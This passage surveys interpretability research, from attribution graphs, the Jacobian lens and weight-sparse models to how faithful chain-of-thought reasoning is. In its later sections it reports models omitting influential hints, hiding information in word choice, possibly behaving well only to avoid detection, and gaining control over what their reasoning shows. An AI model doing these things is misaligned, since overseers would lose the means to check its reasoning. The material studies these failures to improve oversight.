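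For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step account was correct but incomplete.

### Tools that need less human work

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library for making attribution graphs of open models. The library computes a graph from already trained transcoders, displays it in a web browser and lets users change features to test the graph. Outsiders can therefore check published explanations, though they still have to interpret the graphs.

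Anthropic also worked on the interpretation. The Transformer Circuits Thread, its interpretability team's website, lists 2025 work on attention, a new type of transcoder, and AI agents that use interpretability tools to audit models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) acknowledges that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", and introduces a method that turns activations into ordinary text. Text is quicker to read than a graph, but a fluent description can be as unfaithful as Haiku's account of carrying the 1, so it needs the same causal tests.

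### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different way to read a model's intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep a small set of concepts available for many uses, including speech. They borrow the word "workspace" from a theory of human consciousness, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

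Their tool is the Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs. It covers both the next word and words later in the text. The researchers calculated one matrix for each layer:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the residual stream at layer l and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final vector at the same or a later position t′. The derivative measures how much a slight change in h(l, t) would change h(final, t′). Gurnee and colleagues averaged this derivative over many positions in 1,000 texts. To read a new activation, they multiply it by Jₗ and apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

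An attribution graph is exact for one prompt but may not apply to any other. The lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer to read, but it uses the same matrix for every prompt and is only approximately right for each. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers.

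Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model used these concepts by swapping one for another. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with one unspoken step, these swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the unspoken concepts, such as "spider", took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the direction for "spider" already contained a little of the answer "8", both exchanges should have worked at the same depth. The gap therefore suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

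They also found representations of the unspoken concepts without using the lens, and split each one into a part that the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part typically made up only 10% to 15% of the representation, measured by variance. They then exchanged each part separately on 90 questions:

| What they exchanged | New answer matched the exchange |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
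| Readable part of the representation | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the readable part held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by changing the readable part in later layers. This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses, not just a convenient label.

However, much of what a model does never passes through these concepts. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and used the lens to replace the model's concept of "Spanish" with "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. In the layers where the lens works, the concepts it reads account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token,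 and it shows little of use in the first third of the model.

Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public assessment. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that the reviewer's team reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 texts to calculate the matrices. The reviewer found the evidence for intermediate concepts convincing, but noted that the lens mostly shows a model's variables and little of how the model computes them. For example, it can show that Opus 4.5 has reached 21, but not how it added 4 and 17.

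The reviewer considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. An experiment that one reader described in the comments is consistent with this. The reader used the lens to detect when a small model was following a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a method based only on which words appeared in the text, and this difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

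### Whether complex models have short explanations

In May 2025, two months after the Haiku results, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that this whole approach is probably a mistake. They regard neural networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists study large-scale patterns rather than individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should also start from large-scale patterns.

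They also point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep only about a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they write, the model itself could probably be made far smaller. An explanation that kept only the main patterns would leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

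A network's size doesn't reliably predict how long its explanation will be, though. A few lines of trigonometry described what the modular addition network did with its thousands of weights. But people already knew a short rule for that task. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who pointed out that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in a photograph, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

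The Haiku work supports much of their argument. The scrambled request is the kind of unusual case they had in mind. Even addition, which has a very short rule, involved many features. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 two-number sums. Some probably did little more than detect that the text was about numbers, but a complete account would have to include them.

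Their conclusion that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend. They do not discuss the Haiku experiments, in which researchers used a short explanation to predict correctly that replacing Texas with California would change the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. They also cite a study that took months to explain part of one task in the language model Chinchilla. A graph for Haiku takes hours, although it covers only one prompt. The Jacobian lens fits their proposal fairly well, since it is used to study patterns across many neurons without tracing the connections between them.

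Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposing view the principle of explanatory optimism. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned something general, and they conjecture that people can understand it. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for the network's behaviour, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Just as any general-purpose computer can run any program given enough time and memory, they suggest, a person might be able to follow any explanation of a certain kind given enough time and paper. They leave it to future work to define that kind of explanation and prove the claim, but they accept that the field depends on the weak version and that researchers should consider changing direction if it is false.

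As stated, the principle is difficult to test, because its defenders could dismiss whatever nobody understands as unimportant. It also does not quite contradict Hendrycks and Hiscott, who argue that no explanation will be short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim only that people could understand the explanation, and a person can understand a thousand-page proof one page at a time without ever having all of it in mind. Both could be right if people could understand each of a model's mechanisms but there were too many for anyone to study them all.

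In a fair experiment, researchers would decide in advance which behaviours count as important. They would write explanations of different lengths from one set of prompts. Other people would then test the explanations on new prompts, including strange ones, by using them to predict the model's answers and the effects of interventions. The results would favour the optimists if a few pages predicted nearly everything, and Hendrycks and Hiscott if accuracy kept rising with every added page and the remaining mistakes were mostly on unusual prompts.

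Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. Larger models may therefore have more general mechanisms, which would need fewer separate explanations. Larger transcoders for Haiku also made smaller errors with fewer features active at a time. But their features became more specific as the transcoders grew, so a more complete account of the whole model might still be longer.

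## Language models trained with most of their weights set to zero

Anthropic's researchers traced Haiku's answers through a second network because they found the model's own neurons too hard to interpret. One possible cause is that each neuron in an ordinary transformer has many connections, since it can read from and write to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried removing almost all of these connections during training. They hoped that a neuron with only a few connections would have a function that people could work out.

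### Keeping the largest weights

Their models resemble GPT-2 and learned from Python code. At each training step, an ordinary update changes all the weights, and the program then sets all but the largest in each matrix to zero, ignoring plus and minus signs. In this invented example, with an exaggerated update, a matrix has four weights and may keep two:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
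|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.90 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| After the ordinary update | 0.88 | 0.45 | −0.38 | 0.02 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Training starts with all the weights and gradually sets most of them to zero, usually over the first half of the run. Each update also applies to the zeroed weights, so a removed connection can return if it becomes useful. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero. The models also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point. A separate, ordinary table records which token tends to follow which, so the sparse weights do not have to store this.

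### A circuit with nine connections

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, a single entry in an attention head's vectors, or a point where a layer reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. They then trained the switches to minimise

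(error on the task) + k × (number of nodes switched on)

where k sets the cost of each node, much as λ sets the cost of a rule in CORELS. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation over the training text. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which means that it typically gives the right token a probability of about 86% (e⁻⁰·¹⁵).

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works like this:

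1. At the opening mark, a neuron in the first MLP layer becomes active for either kind of mark.
2. Another neuron in that layer is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where a positive value favours a double mark and a negative value favours a single one.

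This circuit is far more detailed than the GPT-2 circuit, whose parts were 26 whole attention heads. It does the task almost perfectly with the rest of the model switched off, and removing it badly damages the model's performance. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore think someone could have understood it without knowing the task in advance.

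Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head tests whether the average is above a threshold, which indicates a nested list. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a list with two has 0.2, so the threshold separates them. After 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, which is below the threshold, so we would expect the model to wrongly close it with one bracket.

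Gao and colleagues found that the full model makes this mistake on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability. They could also make the sparse model err by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list. These are good tests of the explanation because it predicts errors in the whole model, not just in the extracted circuit.

The bracket circuit is harder to isolate, though. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers explained only three circuits this way, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

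### Size and cost

When Gao and colleagues compared sparse and ordinary models with equal loss on general Python code, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. For a model of a given total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and shrank its circuits.

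Adding zeros helps because the choice of connections also stores information. Recording the position of each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits if one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and about 15 bits if one in 10,000 is. A larger model also has fewer connections per neuron if the total number of connections stays the same.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, which suit scattered weights better. Gao and colleagues expect better software and training methods to help, but believe this kind of sparse model can never fully match the efficiency of ordinary models. They also had trouble keeping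 models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as difficult in November 2026.

### Small circuits that mislead

A search for the smallest circuit that performs well may find an unfaithful one, meaning one that the full model does not use. In the forum post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but several of these were unfaithful.

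One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by using the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on the second method alone. But many of the circuits the search found were wrong on nearly all of them.

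Drori also looked for a circuit for an absurd task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. He found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Some nodes responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

These experiments set the removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori chose zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would be more faithful, even though a simple pronoun task took about 100 nodes with that method. The results therefore count against the search method, not sparse training. One commenter suggested removing groups of nodes outside the circuit, chosen either at random or to do the most harm, so that the circuit could not rely on one convenient combination of removals.

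Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task at all. They set a single weight to zero and found where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program to identify those places, such as words about speaking. To test it, they restored the weight only where the program indicated. The description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The strictest version of the test required it to pass reliably on new text:

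| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but at least 85% of the remaining weights had no reliable description. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

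### Bridges to an ordinary model

Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Training encouraged accurate translations and required that a calculation could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the ordinary model.

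The researchers tested the bridges by switching the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type from double to single, then using the bridges to translate that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Researchers can evidently use the bridges to find changes that control the ordinary model, but the two models may still use different circuits. A translated change could work through a pathway that the ordinary model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues demonstrated for other patches. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

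### SoLU and bilinear layers

Other researchers have tried to make models readable by changing the nonlinearity instead of the number of weights. In 2022 Anthropic introduced the Softmax Linear Unit (SoLU), which reduces the average activity of neurons. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, it increased the share of neurons that responded to a single understandable concept without making the model worse at predicting text.

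However, *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) points out that lower activity can hide a neuron's other meanings without removing them, as SoLU's developers acknowledged. A weak signal can still matter if a later step amplifies it. For example, rescaling every vector to length one would turn (0.1, 0) into (1, 0). Drori found that this kind of rescaling helped pruned circuits succeed with signals that would otherwise have been too weak.

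Bilinear layers make the calculation itself easier to analyse. Their neurons have two sets of incoming weights, like those in many current models, but no SiLU function:

activation = (g · x) × (u · x)

A bilinear layer is still nonlinear, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. But it has no threshold, so the effect of its weights doesn't depend on whether a neuron is active. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) shows how to write the whole layer using linear operations and a three-dimensional array of numbers that describes how pairs of inputs interact.

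Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, then split such layers into simpler pieces using eigenvectors. The AND function shows the idea. A bilinear neuron can compute it as x₁x₂, which is the same as

¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

The first square measures what the inputs have in common, and the second measures their difference. Anyone can compute these pieces from the weights without running the model on examples, and together they reproduce the layer exactly. Pearce and colleagues obtained promising results on image classifiers and small language models, and converted an existing language model, TinyLlama-1.1B, to bilinear layers with further training. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) describes the loss in performance as slight compared with the gated layers in current models.

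An exact description can still be very long. A bilinear layer with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million pairs of inputs, counting each input paired with itself, and each output can weight them all differently. Stacking layers makes the description longer, because two bilinear layers can multiply four inputs together and ten can multiply 1,024. The attention layers need a separate explanation.

### Where the complexity goes

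Making one part of a model easier to read can therefore move the complexity elsewhere. In SoLU models it can end up in weak activations, and in bilinear layers it remains in the interactions. Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem when information leaks through their concept scores. Gao and colleagues found that in sparse models, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in harder tasks.

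The total difficulty does not always stay the same. The sparse models' circuits were much smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well, so there was less to explain on those tasks. Spreading a calculation over more parts can also help if it makes each part simpler. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP layer to imitate a much wider one in which only eight neurons were active at a time. Each neuron in the ordinary layer mixed the roles of about 150 neurons from the wide one, and a person might reasonably prefer to study the 150 separate neurons. But a small circuit for one task does not show that the whole sparse model is simpler, because researchers have not explained most of it.

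### The case for complete accounts

Leo Gao nevertheless argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field should keep trying to understand networks fully. His first reason is that partial evidence can mislead. He compares relying on it to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each experiment rules out little. A proper debugger can suddenly show that several assumptions were wrong. Full understanding would matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be behaving well only to avoid detection.

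Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. Supporters of the pragmatic view prefer methods that help with measurable tasks now, but he thinks many of those methods will eventually stop working.

Ambitious research can have measurable goals too. Researchers could simulate a model's activations from written explanations, as Tigges and colleagues later did for single neurons. They could also use causal scrubbing, a strict test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. He sees this as a reason to reward more rigorous work, since a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one.

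One commenter shared Hendrycks and Hiscott's doubt that a person could grasp so much detail. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model. A fairly reliable answer is more realistic, but backup mechanisms like those in GPT-2 make even that difficult. The commenter also wondered how this weaker goal would differ from pragmatic interpretability, but still supported most of the research that Gao describes. Commenting on Gao's announcement of the sparse models, Daniel Kokotajlo noted that a model's high-level goals and principles presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

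Gao proposes working in stages. He thinks better tests could lead to a readable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and that studying it would help researchers build a readable GPT-2. This plan depends on larger models reusing mechanisms from smaller ones. The bracket error is encouraging evidence because it appeared in both sparse and ordinary models, but it involves a very simple mechanism.

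### Who would pay for a readable model

Even if the plan worked, a company would have little commercial reason to use it. Training would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, so a $10 million training run would become a $1 billion to $10 billion one, and running the model would also cost more. A competitor could spend the same money on a much more capable ordinary model. Gao and colleagues accept that their sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

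Less demanding designs take less compute to train. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built something like a sparse autoencoder into the model before every MLP layer. The MLP receives only the few active features, so these are certainly what it uses. A simple formula generates the features' directions, so they don't have to be stored or loaded. Their largest model needed 6.7 times as many tokens as an ordinary model to reach a similar loss, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about eight times as long overall.

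| Design | What people can inspect | Largest size | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Individual connections | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Parity bottleneck | Features entering each MLP layer | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the training cost |
| Steerling-8B | Concepts in one part of the model | 8 billion parameters | Benchmark scores within about 10% of models trained with 2 to 16 times the compute |

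*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports the figures for Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' model with a concept layer. They are evidence that an interpretable model can be competitive. But the designs that take less compute also leave more unexplained. A concept layer does not show how the network arrives at its concepts. Mack and colleagues left the attention layers unchanged because a bottleneck there made the features less interpretable. Automated descriptions of their features also scored lower than those of ordinary sparse autoencoder features, although their features were better for changing the model's answers.

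Even readable models that never become products can be used to test other interpretability methods, as Korznikov and colleagues did with theirs. Their model was trained on children's stories and has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, only eight of which are active at a time. Since the researchers knew which vectors the layer added together, they could check whether a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder recovered them. They compared each true vector with the closest one that each method had found. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. Nobody could make this comparison in Claude or GPT-2, because their true vectors are unknown. However, a method that works on a model with neurons this easy to read may do worse on an ordinary one.

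To save money, Gao and colleagues also suggest training a sparse model with bridges on one narrow subject, such as deception or refusals. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing models, since ordinary models will always be cheaper to run. In both cases, a company could keep its ordinary model and spend extra only on explaining it.

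### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes keeping the architecture unchanged and using interpretability to control ordinary training, an approach the company calls intentional design. In its example, a model trains on many texts in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also learns to talk like a pirate.

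Before updating the model, a developer could estimate how much the text would affect each feature in a sparse autoencoder:

effect on feature i = average over the text of fᵢ(dᵢ · g)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient, which describes how changing the model's activations would change its error. If the features have accurate labels, the developer can see that the text affects both maths and pirate speech, and choose to keep only the effect on maths.

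Removing the pirate direction from the gradient fails because training on the text still rewards talking like a pirate, so the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, including one it used to reduce made-up facts. In that work, a probe detects likely errors and supplies a reward for avoiding them. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so training cannot make the probe miss errors by changing the activations it reads. Goodfire reports that this method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect errors in the trained model.

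This gives companies a better commercial reason to invest in interpretability, since it could make training more efficient and the model more useful. But it doesn't make the finished model easy to read. It also relies on feature labels, which may be incomplete or become wrong as training changes the model. Goodfire acknowledges that its methods so far control fairly simple behaviours.

Using interpretability tools in training can also make them less reliable for testing the model later, because the model may only have learned to pass their checks. Goodfire suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. This would help only if the two sets did not miss the same problems, which is hard to establish when both depend on the same incomplete understanding of the model.

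## Reasoning written out in words

Reasoning models seem to avoid the difficulty of reading a network's numbers because they write out intermediate steps in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this text as in a sense "pre-interpreted", since it consists of sentences that nobody has to decode. Many researchers treat it as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought presented them as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

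### Why the words matter to the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The model can therefore use a chain of thought when it writes the answer that follows. Haiku's mistaken account of its own addition came after the answer, so it could not have affected that answer.

On hard problems, a model often has to write out its reasoning. A transformer with 50 layers can do at most 50 layers of calculation in a row before it produces a token. Attention doesn't extend this limit, because a layer can read from earlier positions only what lower layers have already put there. To build on a result from the top layer, the model must write a token and read it back in at the first layer. If a calculation needs 200 layers in a row, the model has to pass intermediate results through the text at least three times.

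A token carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe turning the model's computation into a written account as "lossy compression".

A model's written reasoning can also be misleading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three ways this can happen. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra tokens for calculation, regardless of what the text means. Or it may hide information in its choice of words.

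Training for correct answers does little to prevent any of this. Two chains of thought that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one leaves out what decided the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed the same.

### Necessary and decorative steps

One way to test whether a model uses its written reasoning is to remove the text and see if the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with one family of models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) reports that they found dependence on the text increased with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. The questions may have been easy enough for the larger models to answer without written reasoning.

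Researchers can test single steps in the same way. In this invented example, a model works out how many eggs are left:

1. Five boxes of 12 hold 60 eggs.
2. Let me check: 5 × 12 = 60.
3. Nine are broken, so 51 are left.

If deleting step 2 leaves the answer at 51, the check did not affect the answer, although it looks like verification. But deleting step 1 might not change the answer either, because step 2 also contains the 60. As with the OR network, testing one piece at a time can make necessary information look unimportant.

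*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored each step in models' solutions, mostly to maths problems, by how much it affected the answer. Only a small share of the steps had much effect, and they were scattered among the rest, so a reader could not find them by looking in one part of the text. The scoring method is approximate and may miss some causal pathways. Still, the researchers cut chains of thought down to the high-scoring steps and trained models on the shorter versions without losing performance.

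### The hint experiments

A chain of thought can also leave out something that affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced the standard test for this in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that if similar prompts differ only in the cue, and the stated reasons don't account for the difference in answers, the prompt must be affecting the answer at least partly by some route other than those reasons.

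In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without one of six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, data labels containing the answer, and an answer key obtained without permission. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. It did in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training on correct answers raised the rates modestly before they levelled off.

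Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Suppose a model answers B without a hint, and the hint points to D, which is wrong. The case counts only if the model then answers D. Across five kinds of written hint, this happened in 10,276 of 29,880 runs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 7,161 of those cases, so the overall rate was

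7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

Young also used a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. These are the rates for six of the 12 models:

| Model | Keywords and panel | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
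| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. Model size predicted very little, and the kind of hint mattered more. Claude judged that models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

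At least three studies have measured how often DeepSeek-R1 describes a cue's influence on its answer. Chen and colleagues found a rate of 39%, Young found 74.8%, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%. Young's cues were more explicit than Chen's, and the judging differed too, so rates from different studies are a poor basis for comparing models. Comparisons within a study are more informative. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek's non-reasoning model described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, so reasoning models do seem to report such influence more often.

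People who read only the final answer learn much less than those who read the chain of thought. In Young's study, a keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. For example, a hint that a professor favors answer D might lead a model to generate only arguments for D, and those arguments might then lead it to choose D. The text would describe a real part of the process but omit the hint that started it.

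Zaman and Srivastava tested this idea on three small models. The hint test classed at least 80% of the relevant cases as unfaithful. But when they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer often changed. For one model and type of hint, it changed in up to 60% of cases. A separate analysis found that hints could act partly through the written reasoning even when the text never mentioned them.

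The models also answered each question many times. One model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts, though the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance that the models would mention hints in data labels or visual markers.

This is good evidence that the text is more than decoration, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads only one response. If a model mentions a hint 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 independent attempts is about 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶), while any single response has an 87% chance of omitting it. A patient who wants to know why a model recommended a treatment needs to know whether an irrelevant suggestion influenced the recommendation, even if the medical arguments did too.

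### When a model cannot do without the text

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that hint experiments don't show what happens when reasoning matters, because the hints are too easy. A model can understand a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. If it needs several steps to work out what a hint means, some of those steps should appear in the text.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts. Researchers then supplied clues to the answers, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The researchers also measured how well the model could understand each clue without written reasoning.

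METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing. A model plausibly failed both to show its main steps and to mention the clue in only three runs, and even those may have been labeling errors. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments. For example, a model given the clue "7 + 8 × 2" would pass if it claimed to have dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2 and then adding 7, because it showed the calculation, even though it lied about the source. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful, even on complex clues.

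The written steps are enough for many purposes. In METR's experiment, a second model that saw the problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well when the clues were trivial. However, METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The result also applies only to tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning, and there are fewer of these as models improve.

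### Newer models and shorter reasoning

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed two measures of written reasoning: legibility, which is how easily a person can follow it, and coverage, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on both. But high coverage does not show that the model used the reasoning, because a complete argument written after the decision would score just as well.

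More recent results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model read Astra's chains of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer or which steps it had taken on a maths problem with few possible solutions. At most lengths of reasoning, the second model did worse than when it read the chains of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

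OpenAI attributes the decline mostly to shorter, less informative chains of thought, some of them empty. The gap between the models narrowed when both wrote at length, but it did not always close. In one test, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its chain of thought seemed independent of that opinion. Even so, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

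Astra can also do far more than its predecessors with written reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. METR's finding is not reassuring about such tasks, because the model can do them without writing down the steps. OpenAI also reports that Astra is better than its predecessors at controlling what its chain of thought contains, which makes the text less trustworthy as evidence.

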